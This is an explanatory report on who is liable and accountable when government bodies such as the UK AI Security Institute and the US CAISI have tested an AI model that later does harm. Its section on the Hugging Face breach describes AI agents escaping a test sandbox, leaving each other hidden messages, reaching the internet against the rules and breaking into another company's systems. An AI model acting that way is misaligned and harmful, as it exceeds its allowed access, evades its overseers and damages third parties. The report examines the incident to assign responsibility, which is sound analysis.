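# Who answers when a government has tested an AI model: liability and accountability of state reviewers, developers and contractors

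## What have governments taken on by testing AI models?

Since 2023 several governments have set up organisations that examine powerful AI models for danger. They test, for instance, whether a model can help someone break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon, and whether it can escape human control. These state safety bodies do not necessarily have the power to stop a model's release. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025; the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department; and the European Commission's AI Office. The Trump administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, but most of the events below happened under the older name.

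If a model that one of these bodies has examined later does serious harm, injured people may want compensation, and legislators and the public will want an explanation. Someone who is liable has a legal duty to compensate for harm or provide some other remedy, while someone who is accountable has a duty to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a parliament or an inquiry, that can judge it and impose consequences. Liability and accountability both depend partly on what the government had undertaken to do. An official who comments on a company's own test results has undertaken much less than one who approves a new medicine for sale.

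### From advice to approval

Forms of government involvement with AI models can be roughly ranked by how much influence they give officials over whether, when and in what state a model reaches the public.

| Step | What the government does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research and advice | Studies risks, writes guidance, builds test methods | AISI's free testing software, Inspect |
| Voluntary testing | Tests a model that the developer chooses to hand over | AISI's and CAISI's agreements with developers |
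| Publishing results | Tells the public what the tests found | CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 |
| Recommending fixes | Reports weaknesses to the developer, or tests the repair | CAISI's tests of new safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 |
| Delaying release | Asks or orders the developer to hold a model back | The limited first release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
| Formal approval | Decides whether the developer may release the model at all | The US export licence for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |

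"Review" means any government examination of a model, whether voluntary or required. "Approval" means a government decision that a developer must obtain before releasing a model. None of the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union requires approval for AI models in general. The export licence in the last row applied to two models for less than three weeks.

Governments can take these steps out of order. Officials can delay a model without publishing anything, and they can recommend a fix that the developer ignores. At the lower steps the developer still makes every decision about release, but at the higher steps the government's conduct helps determine whether the model is on the market.

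### The bodies and their powers

AISI relies on developers to give it access to the models it tests. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July 2026 that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all give it early access to their main new models, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). AISI's testers also find weaknesses for companies to fix. The technical documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered and none from CAISI, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

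AISI has no power to compel developers. In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stressed that AISI is not a regulator. The committee listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of statutory access to models and of any power to restrict or halt a release. It warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that anyone will act when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's. In practice, if AISI thinks a model is too dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer's view prevails.

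The British government announced plans to change this in 2024 by putting AISI on a statutory footing. In October 2026 it tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The committee's list a month later suggests that much was still missing.

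CAISI has no more legal power than its British counterpart, AISI, and much less money. NIST, the standards institute that houses it, describes its remit in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models. No statute sets out these tasks, and Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In June the administration stopped it from publishing model assessments, Transformer reported, although NIST lists one of GLM-5.2, which came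 out on 16 June.

The Commerce Department's coercive powers belong to a different office from the one that tests AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls, and can require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology to foreigners. This separation between testing and export control became important in June 2026.

The European AI Office has a firmer legal basis. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, compares the American, British and European approaches and notes that the EU's AI Act is a binding statute, with mandatory duties for providers of general-purpose AI and significant penalties. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and request that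 the provider reduce a serious risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses access or ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could impose these fines. The Act does not require providers to get approval before selling a model, though they must notify the Commission if the model has "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models.

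The AI Office can compel a test and act on the result, while AISI and CAISI need the developer's consent to test a model and can only use persuasion afterwards. If a harmful model is released, the AI Office can therefore be accused of not using its powers to stop it, whereas AISI has no such powers.

### What officials have said about responsibility

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met the heads of the main AI companies and agreed to collaborate on testing new models. The text they issued, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), describes safety as a shared responsibility, "in particular" between those who develop AI systems and those who deploy them. Developers are to devise and conduct safety tests and reduce the risks they find. Governments accepted responsibility for the overall framework in their countries,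 including standards, and recognised an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluate the most advanced models. They did not accept a share of the responsibility for any particular model, but they kept their existing responsibility to protect citizens against critical risks.

AISI was more explicit three months later. Describing its approach to evaluations, the AI Safety Institute (2024) called itself a "secondary check" and an additional layer of oversight, not a regulator. It said that its tests were preliminary and not a comprehensive assessment, and that it did not aim to designate any system as safe. It gave developers feedback with no warranty of accuracy and disclaimed responsibility for their decisions to release. That November, its director and its chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that the tests were not "government safety certificates" and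 that the companies were ultimately responsible for the safety of their models.

With these disclaimers, AISI warns developers not to treat a test report that raises no concerns as a pass. But the disclaimers cannot bind a hospital or bank that never dealt with AISI and is attacked by a criminal using a model that AISI had examined. Ilott and Leung also described a larger purpose for evaluations, which is to give governments an empirical basis for deciding "if, when and how to intervene". A government that has paid for such evaluations will find it harder to plead ignorance if it then does nothing.

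In January 2026 the government was asked in a parliamentary question what ministers could do to delay or prohibit the release of a model that AISI judged a serious risk for the development of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that the government believed in regulating AI at the point of use. Narayan added that ministers could exclude risky suppliers from public contracts under the Procurement Act 2023, that a range of laws protected the country against chemical and biological incidents, and that AISI worked with developers on reducing risks. The answer did not identify any power to stop a release, and excluding a company from government contracts would not keep its model from anyone else.

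The tone had changed by 12 October, when Narayan (2026), in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, called keeping the country safe the government's first responsibility and promised to use every available power and to legislate wherever necessary. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day, reported his message that developers should not release a system whose risks they could not adequately control. That message still relies on developers' judgement. But by describing public safety as the government's first duty and confirming in the same speech that AISI is testing the latest models, Narayan has made it politically difficult for the government to blame only the developer for a later disaster.

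### Executive Order 14409

The United States took a different route, through its security agencies. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of the order concerns the defence of government computer networks, but Section 3 deals with the release of new models and gave officials 60 days to build two things.

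One was a classified benchmark, a secret group of tests that measures how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. Officials also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence service, makes that designation after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. Because the criteria are secret, developers may not know beforehand whether a model will meet them, as the law firm Ropes & Gray observed.

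The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", selected organisations that receive it ahead of the public, and can work with officials to choose those partners. This first, limited release may come well before the general one.

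Two clauses limit what the government took on. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, its agencies or its officials. A person harmed by a model that the NSA had examined could not sue under the order and would have to base the claim on another legal duty.

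Section 3(c) only prevents officials from using section 3 as the basis for a licensing scheme. Section 5(a) expressly preserves the powers that Congress has granted in other laws.

The review is also narrow in scope. Its benchmark covers cyber capabilities, so testing a model's usefulness for biological weapons is still left to CAISI's voluntary agreements. The order does not mention CAISI, and the Commerce Department takes part in an advisory role, through the director of NIST. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified further gaps that could open if major developers do not take part, if officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the danger. The White House announced that it had met the 1 August deadline for the framework but would not disclose the contents, according to Constantin's *The White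 House says its AI framework is done* (2026). It had still not published them on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

Ten days after the order, the government used one of those other laws. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round its safeguards, and senior officials learned of it.

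On Friday 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could access either model. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone late that evening (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect at once and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

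The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* described the tool as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented.

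The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the government require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

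The department had never relied so heavily on either ground. It had not previously treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its source code or its weights (the numbers that training produces), as controlled technology. It also counted remote use of a model over the internet as an export, although its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had taken the opposite view of cloud software and a bill to grant it that power was pending in Congress. A rule about particular countries is also an odd basis for a licence requirement that covers every foreigner in the world. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, soon sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's statutory authority. A cautious official has to consider both complaints like this one, that the government intervened too much, and complaints from victims of a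 released model that it intervened too little.

Anthropic disputed the need for the order. It said that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the single working exploit in Amazon's report. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests than before. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

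### The delay and release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still under restriction, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. At the administration's request, it limited the first release to customers whom the government had cleared. About 20 companies received access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI submitted names and officials gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). No letter or licence requirement obliged OpenAI to do this. The company called the arrangement voluntary and short-term, and said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

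More testing and meetings followed. On 7 July a source told reporters that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and the general launch took place on 9 July. A White House official rejected the source's description in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that decisions on timing and scope rested entirely with the companies, and the June order barred any mandatory licensing.

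The official had a point about the law, since no statute required OpenAI to wait. But the statement is harder to reconcile with what happened. OpenAI held back a finished product at the government's request, sold it only to customers whom officials had cleared, and released it generally after government tests, all within weeks of an order that had taken a competitor's models off the market. Roytburg and Nolan reported that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result an informal licensing regime with no consistent rules. If the government approved GPT-5.6, people harmed by the model could ask whether officials approved it carelessly, but if OpenAI alone decided to release it, they could only ask why officials did not do more.

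CAISI's role in both episodes was technical. Its researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", though CAISI's own findings are not public. CAISI also ran the additional tests on GPT-5.6, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Transformer describes the Fable and Mythos order as the product of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which CAISI's evaluations seem to have mattered little. It describes CAISI as similarly peripheral to the decisions on GPT-5.6. A later review of whether the United States assessed these models competently would have to examine the testers' work and, separately, what senior officials did with it.

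### Negligence and immunity

A person who sues over harm caused by someone else's carelessness usually does so in negligence. To succeed, the claimant must show four things: that the defendant owed a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming people in the claimant's position; that the defendant breached that duty by falling below a reasonable standard; that the breach caused the harm; and that the law compensates that kind of loss.

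Suppose a state safety body tests a model and carelessly overlooks its ability to break into hospital systems. The developer releases the model, and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital. The carelessness may be easy to prove, but a duty of care is harder to establish because the testers had no dealings with the hospital. They failed to prevent harm but did not cause it or make it worse, and courts are generally slower to impose duties for such omissions. Causation is also hard to prove. If the body had no power to stop the release, the developer might have gone ahead even after a correct warning. If weaker models could have done the same damage, as Anthropic argued about the Fable jailbreak, the criminal might have succeeded anyway. Each step up the ladder towards formal approval weakens the argument that the developer would have gone ahead regardless, and formal approval removes it.

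Immunity, by contrast, bars a claim even where the defendant's carelessness caused the loss, so a court may dismiss the case without deciding whether the officials did their job properly. Legislatures and courts grant it to governments partly to keep judges from second-guessing policy and to keep officials from making every decision with a lawsuit in mind. It protects only against claims for compensation, so a minister whose department is immune can still face questions in parliament or before a public inquiry.

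## What does it mean to hold a state safety body responsible?

People who call a government responsible for a disaster may mean that preventing it was the government's job, that the government caused it, or that officials deserve blame for it. They may also mean that the state owes compensation, or only that someone owes the public an explanation. One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, a department with immunity may owe no compensation for carelessness that still deserves blame.

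### The senses of "responsible"

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to separate most of these meanings. The captain's job made him responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. He got drunk every night and lost the ship. He insisted that exceptional winter storms were responsible, which was a claim about causes. The courts held him criminally responsible for his negligence and legally responsible for the loss of life and property. He was also morally responsible for the deaths. Doctors had considered whether he was sane, and therefore responsible for his actions at all.

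The encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* describes the four senses of the word that Hart drew from the story. Role responsibility means having the duties that come with a position. Causal responsibility means having brought something about. Liability responsibility means being open to punishment, blame or a claim for compensation, so it can be moral or legal. Capacity responsibility is the ability to understand and control what one is doing.

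AISI's role is to test models and inform the government. If a criminal attacks a hospital with a model that AISI tested, the criminal caused the harm, and AISI, like a forecaster who missed a storm, failed to predict it. Capacity is harder to apply to an organisation, which has no mind, but it can be judged by the organisation's staff, money, access to models and legal powers. As Greenberg explains in a comparison of Hart with the philosopher Joseph Raz, Hart held people responsible for negligence only if they had the capacity to do what the law required. Testers with a small budget and no right of access to models can therefore offer an excuse that the ministers who set their budget and powers cannot.

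Accountability, as the political scientist Mark Bovens uses the word, includes a duty to explain oneself to a forum. A body that did everything right still owes this explanation, because the forum cannot know that until it has asked. In *Analysing and Assessing Public Accountability*, Bovens (2006) proposes judging accountability arrangements from three perspectives: whether citizens and their representatives can control the government (democratic), whether the arrangement prevents abuses of power (constitutional), and whether the government learns from its mistakes (cybernetic). A secret inquiry into a missed danger might teach the testers a great deal but leave voters unable to judge their ministers.

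A forum also has to decide whom to question. So many people contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. In a model review, one person chooses the tests, another decides that four days is long enough, and someone else writes the summary. The minister may not read it, and the legislature may not have given the minister any power to act.

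Thompson preferred to ask what each official contributed, by act or omission, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. He rejected blaming only the person at the top, because that spares the subordinates who made the mistake and often ends with a minister "taking responsibility" without facing any consequences. He also rejected blaming everyone collectively, because that treats the tester who raised the alarm like the manager who ignored it. Thompson's approach works well for blame, but compensation is different because an injured person needs a defendant who can pay and should not have to find out which employee made the mistake.

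### The conditions for blame

Moral blame usually requires knowledge and control. For a body that failed to prevent a harm, we can divide these requirements into five conditions: its job included preventing that kind of harm, it knew or should have known of the danger, it had the power and means to act, it fell short of reasonable conduct, and acting would have made a difference. Courts apply their own versions of these moral conditions.

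Almost anyone could prevent some harm, so a body should be blamed only for failing to do its job. That job depends partly on how the government uses the body, so the body can't escape blame just by describing its job narrowly. AISI called itself a secondary check, for example, but Narayan cited its work with developers in an answer to Parliament in January. A minister who presents AISI's work as a protection for the public gives AISI a larger task than the one described in its disclaimers, and takes on a duty to ensure that AISI can perform it.

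What a body should have known depends on how good the available tests are. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in its first year, describes three tiers of testing. Light automated tests have low accuracy and take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. If they show something worrying, AISI moves on to more manual tests, and then to several weeks of intensive probing by experts. AISI did not know how often the light tests would miss a danger that the deeper ones would find. It also said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out the full abilities a determined attacker might reach.

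A state safety body is therefore not always to blame for what it did not know. It is plainly at fault if it ignored an alarm from its own automated tests. Running out of time is a better excuse, unless the body accepted the deadline without telling anyone what it had left untested.

A body without the power to stop a release cannot be at fault for failing to stop it, but it may be at fault for never asking for that power. Writing about the many-hands problem in 2014, Thompson argued that particular officials should be responsible for an organisation's design, including noticing when its structure will let failures through. On this view, the head of a testing body has a duty to report when its powers are inadequate, and ministers have a duty to respond.

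A government may, however, have respectable reasons for refusing to license AI models, such as the harm from wrong decisions or the risk that officials will use licences to favour one company. Lack of power is then the result of a policy that people can criticise, but it does not by itself prove neglect. It also does not excuse every failure. AISI cannot block a model, but it can warn the developer, ministers, hospitals and the public, and people can blame it if it fails to warn them.

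**Reasonable conduct.** Hindsight distorts this judgement more than the others. Once a model has done harm, a test result that pointed to the danger looks unmistakable, and people forget the many similar results that led nowhere. A fair forum would look at records from the time, such as the test plan, the hours available, the results and the messages that staff passed on. It could also ask an independent team to repeat the review with the tools that existed then. If that team found the danger within two days, the original testers would need to explain why they missed it.

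**Making a difference.** As with causation in negligence, a body may be able to argue that its mistake changed nothing. This is a good defence against blame for the harm, and usually against a claim for compensation, but a poor one against the charge of carelessness. A night watchman who sleeps through a burglary he could not have stopped is not to blame for the theft, but he is still a bad watchman and his employer may dismiss him.

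### How much does one missed danger prove?

A single failure can be weak evidence that a state safety body was careless. Suppose the body tests 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous. A careful test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models and misses two on average, while a careless test catches 50 per cent and misses five. If the careful testers never raise a false alarm, they pass 192 models, of which two are dangerous. Their review greatly reduces the chance that a model on the market is dangerous, from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 96, but does not eliminate it.

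Suppose one of the dangerous models does harm after the testers passed it, and an observer had previously put the chance that they were careless at 20 per cent. The probability that they were careless and missed this model is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. The probability that they were careful and missed it is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. Given the miss, the chance that they were careless is 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.16), or about 38 per cent. That is almost double the observer's original estimate and a good reason to investigate, but the testers were still more likely to have been careful than careless.

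Other evidence changes the figure much more. The table is based on the assumptions that the testers are either always careful or always careless, and that missing one model does not make them more likely to miss another.

| What the observer learns | Chance that the testers were careless |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| They missed one particular dangerous model | 38% |
| They missed two particular dangerous models | 61% |
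| They missed five of the ten and caught five | 70% |
| They missed two of the ten and caught eight | 4% |

Judged on two misses alone, the testers look likely to be at fault, with a probability of 61 per cent. Adding eight catches to the record almost clears them. Outsiders hear about the misses because those do harm, but they seldom hear about the catches, because the developer fixes the model before anyone else sees the problem. A forum therefore needs to know about a testing body's unpublished successes to judge it fairly. By stopping CAISI from publishing model assessments, the US administration has also made it harder for CAISI's staff to defend themselves.

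Real misses are less independent than the table assumes, because one blind spot in a set of tests can let several similar models through. A second miss of the same kind therefore adds less evidence than the table suggests, but it may raise a different complaint, that the testers did not learn from the first.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off, on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws. The agents worked in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the open internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they escaped through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the service that supplied them with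 software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their exercises. Between 10 and 13 July, they used login credentials left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of the workers that serve its datasets and to download four private code repositories.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the compromise, and the company used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the attack with its own tests.

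OpenAI (2026) initially said that the models involved in the breach included GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the GPT-5.6 models, and a stronger pre-release model. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this wording left room for others. The later technical report identifies two models. An internal research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for teamwork between agents, only a few employees used it, and OpenAI never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. One of its agents reproduced an exploit and ran code on another Hugging Face worker, and others copied limited amounts of protected data. A third model, also internal, attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July, after the breach. OpenAI said that Astra, the model it was preparing for release, was not involved.

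As far as the public record shows, governments had examined only one of the two models. CAISI had tested GPT-5.6 before its general launch on 9 July. AISI had evaluated Sol too, and OpenAI cited AISI's finding that such models could increasingly sustain long, complex cyber operations. OpenAI's account of the intrusion mentions no government review of the internal model, and neither government is known to have examined how OpenAI used models inside the company. The voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 was not yet due. It might not have helped anyway, because it provides for government access before a release, and this model was not going to be released.

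The case for blaming the testers is therefore weak. No state safety body is known to have been assigned to supervise OpenAI's internal experiments, and neither AISI nor CAISI had the power to stop them. They knew in general terms that Sol was good at hacking, but OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 put the model below the company's highest danger level. Even a perfect review of Sol would have covered only the lesser of the two models that broke in, and not the sandbox.

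OpenAI meets the conditions much more clearly. It designed the experiment, could stop it at any time and had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages in Artifactory and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. They took the service offline and blocked the routes they knew about. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents found a new route the next day.

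OpenAI concedes in its report that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. That is a fair description of the alert of 27 June, but by 5 July the responders had evidence of a serious compromise and did not need hindsight to see that the sandbox was failing. The report also contains a small example of the many-hands problem. Some employees had seen the agents' message board, but its existence and significance were not apparent to the leaders in charge of incident response when they restarted the tests.

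Governments can still be criticised for leaving internal use to the companies. The British government knew of this gap well before July 2026, since AISI's *Early lessons* had already described testing models during training, when they first surpass earlier ones, as more sophisticated than testing around release. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan what reporting rules applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), is an example of accountability without liability, because she demanded an explanation from a minister whose officials had probably done nothing wrong.

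OpenAI made the main changes itself. According to its account of its preparations for Astra, it shut down the internal model and its derivatives and paused a large training run, which it restarted on 28 August after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before employees use it, according to the GPT-6 Astra system card.

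### AISI's December finding

In November AISI had the specific knowledge that governments had lacked in July. AISI uses practice networks called cyber ranges to test whether models can hack without help. It had built Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, to be the hardest of these ranges. Earlier ranges contained a deliberate weakness for the model to find, but Zero Energy did not. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November. The model took over the network in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

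AISI published the result on 1 December, about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on the market. OpenAI's system card of 17 November had rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the company's highest level. A model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. AISI concluded that its results supported the rating.

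The finding is strong evidence of what the model can do, but weaker evidence of what customers can do with it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the testers had disabled the cyber safeguards. No security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for users who wanted broader access. AISI therefore knew that the model would be dangerous if someone got round its protections, but could not learn from the Zero Energy test how likely that was.

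Suppose that a criminal does get round them and attacks a British hospital. AISI's task was to find this danger, and it did. It had no power to block the release, so the remaining question is whether it warned the right people in time. OpenAI already knew, as its own rating shows. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had reviewed the design of the range, published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) alongside AISI's finding, telling all organisations that the risks had changed. This warning came two weeks after launch, but OpenAI's rating was public throughout, and anyone who objected to the delay would have to show that the hospital would have used the extra fortnight to protect itself. It would be much easier to hold AISI responsible if it had kept the result to itself.

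Ministers would have more to explain, because they are responsible for AISI's powers and could no longer claim to be unaware that it lacks the power to stop a release. A parliamentary question had drawn their attention to this gap in January, and the Commons committee listed it again on 18 November, one day after OpenAI published the system card.

They could still argue that filling it would have changed nothing. A reasonable minister with the power to block GPT-6.2 Astra might have let it through, given its safeguards and its value to network defenders. A British ban would also have stopped sales only in Britain, so the criminal could have attacked the hospital from a country where the model was still on sale.

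## Can victims sue the United States over a failed review?

Victims can sue, but they will probably lose unless officials broke a specific rule for conducting the review. Suppose CAISI agrees to test a developer's new model, and CAISI's written procedure includes an exercise in which the model tries to break into a simulated hospital network. The tester skips the exercise, the other tests show nothing alarming, and CAISI raises no concerns. The developer releases the model. A criminal uses it to shut down the computers of a hospital in Pennsylvania, and a patient dies because her doctors cannot see her test results. Her family's claim against the government may depend on whether the procedure required testers to run the hospital exercise or only allowed them to.

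### Consent to be sued

The United States has sovereign immunity, so nobody can sue it without its consent. For much of the country's history, people injured by a federal employee's carelessness had to persuade Congress to pass a private bill compensating them, as Contino and Kuersten (2023) explain in *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*. In 1946, Congress passed the Federal Tort Claims Act, which gave more general consent to suits over torts, civil wrongs such as negligence for which a court can award compensation. The government paid about $525 million under the act in the 2022 fiscal year.

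Some successful claims concern harm that federal employees caused directly. A federal appeals court upheld the government's liability for the death of a kidnapping victim whom an FBI agent shot, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Says Feds Liable For Hostage Death, But Cuts Award*. A failed review is a harder case because the criminal, not the tester, attacks the hospital.

The Federal Tort Claims Act covers the "negligent or wrongful act or omission" of a federal employee at work, if a private person in the same position would be liable under the law of the state where the employee acted. For a test at NIST's headquarters, that means Maryland law, including its rules on which state's law governs an injury elsewhere. The act does not cover the mistakes of independent contractors.

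The family must sue the government rather than the tester, because federal law protects its employees from personal liability for negligence at work. They have two years to submit a claim to the Commerce Department. They can go to court only if the department rejects the claim or fails to decide it within six months. A judge then hears the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages.

The words "negligent or wrongful" also rule out strict liability, or liability without fault. In *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), North Carolina property owners sought compensation for damage from the sonic boom of military aircraft. They had no proof that anyone had planned or flown the mission carelessly, but argued that the government should pay because the activity was so dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected the claim. The hospital family therefore cannot argue that the government should pay simply because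 it helped bring a dangerous model to market.

### When does a tester owe a duty?

A court may compare CAISI with a private person even though private people do not usually test AI models for threats to national security. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that it should be immune when it performed "uniquely governmental functions". A tug and its barge had run aground on an island off Louisiana after a Coast Guard lighthouse went dark, and water damaged the cargo. The claimants said the Coast Guard had failed to check and repair the light properly. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the Coast Guard did not have to provide a light, but once it had done so and led sailors to rely on it, it had to take reasonable care to keep the light working or warn them that it was out.

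*United States v. Olson* (2005) is closer to AI testing. Injured mine workers in Arizona blamed federal mine inspectors, and the Court told judges to compare the inspectors with private people who carry out safety inspections. CAISI's nearest private equivalent is a testing laboratory.

Many state courts use section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, to decide whether such a laboratory owes a duty to strangers. The section applies to someone who undertakes a service for one person and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect others. A provider who performs the service carelessly may be liable for physical harm to those others if the carelessness increased the risk, if the provider had taken over a duty that the first person owed to the victims, or if the harm occurred because someone relied on the service.

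CAISI does not fit easily into any of these. A skipped test leaves the model as dangerous as it was before CAISI looked at it. CAISI adds its tests to the developer's own and does not take over the developer's duties. The patient had probably never heard of CAISI, let alone relied on it.

The family's best evidence would be proof that the developer relied on CAISI. For example, a manager might have cancelled the company's own hospital exercise because CAISI was supposed to run one. The developer's reliance can be enough under section 324A, and would also help show that CAISI's carelessness increased the risk. Without such evidence, the claim could fail even if no exception applied. A bank that lost only money would struggle even with such evidence, because the section covers physical harm.

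### The discretionary function exception

The act withdraws the government's consent to be sued for certain claims, even where a private person would be liable. The exception most likely to defeat the family's claim covers claims based on a federal employee's "discretionary function or duty". It applies even if the employee abused the discretion. Congress did not define the term, so the Supreme Court has defined it in a series of cases.

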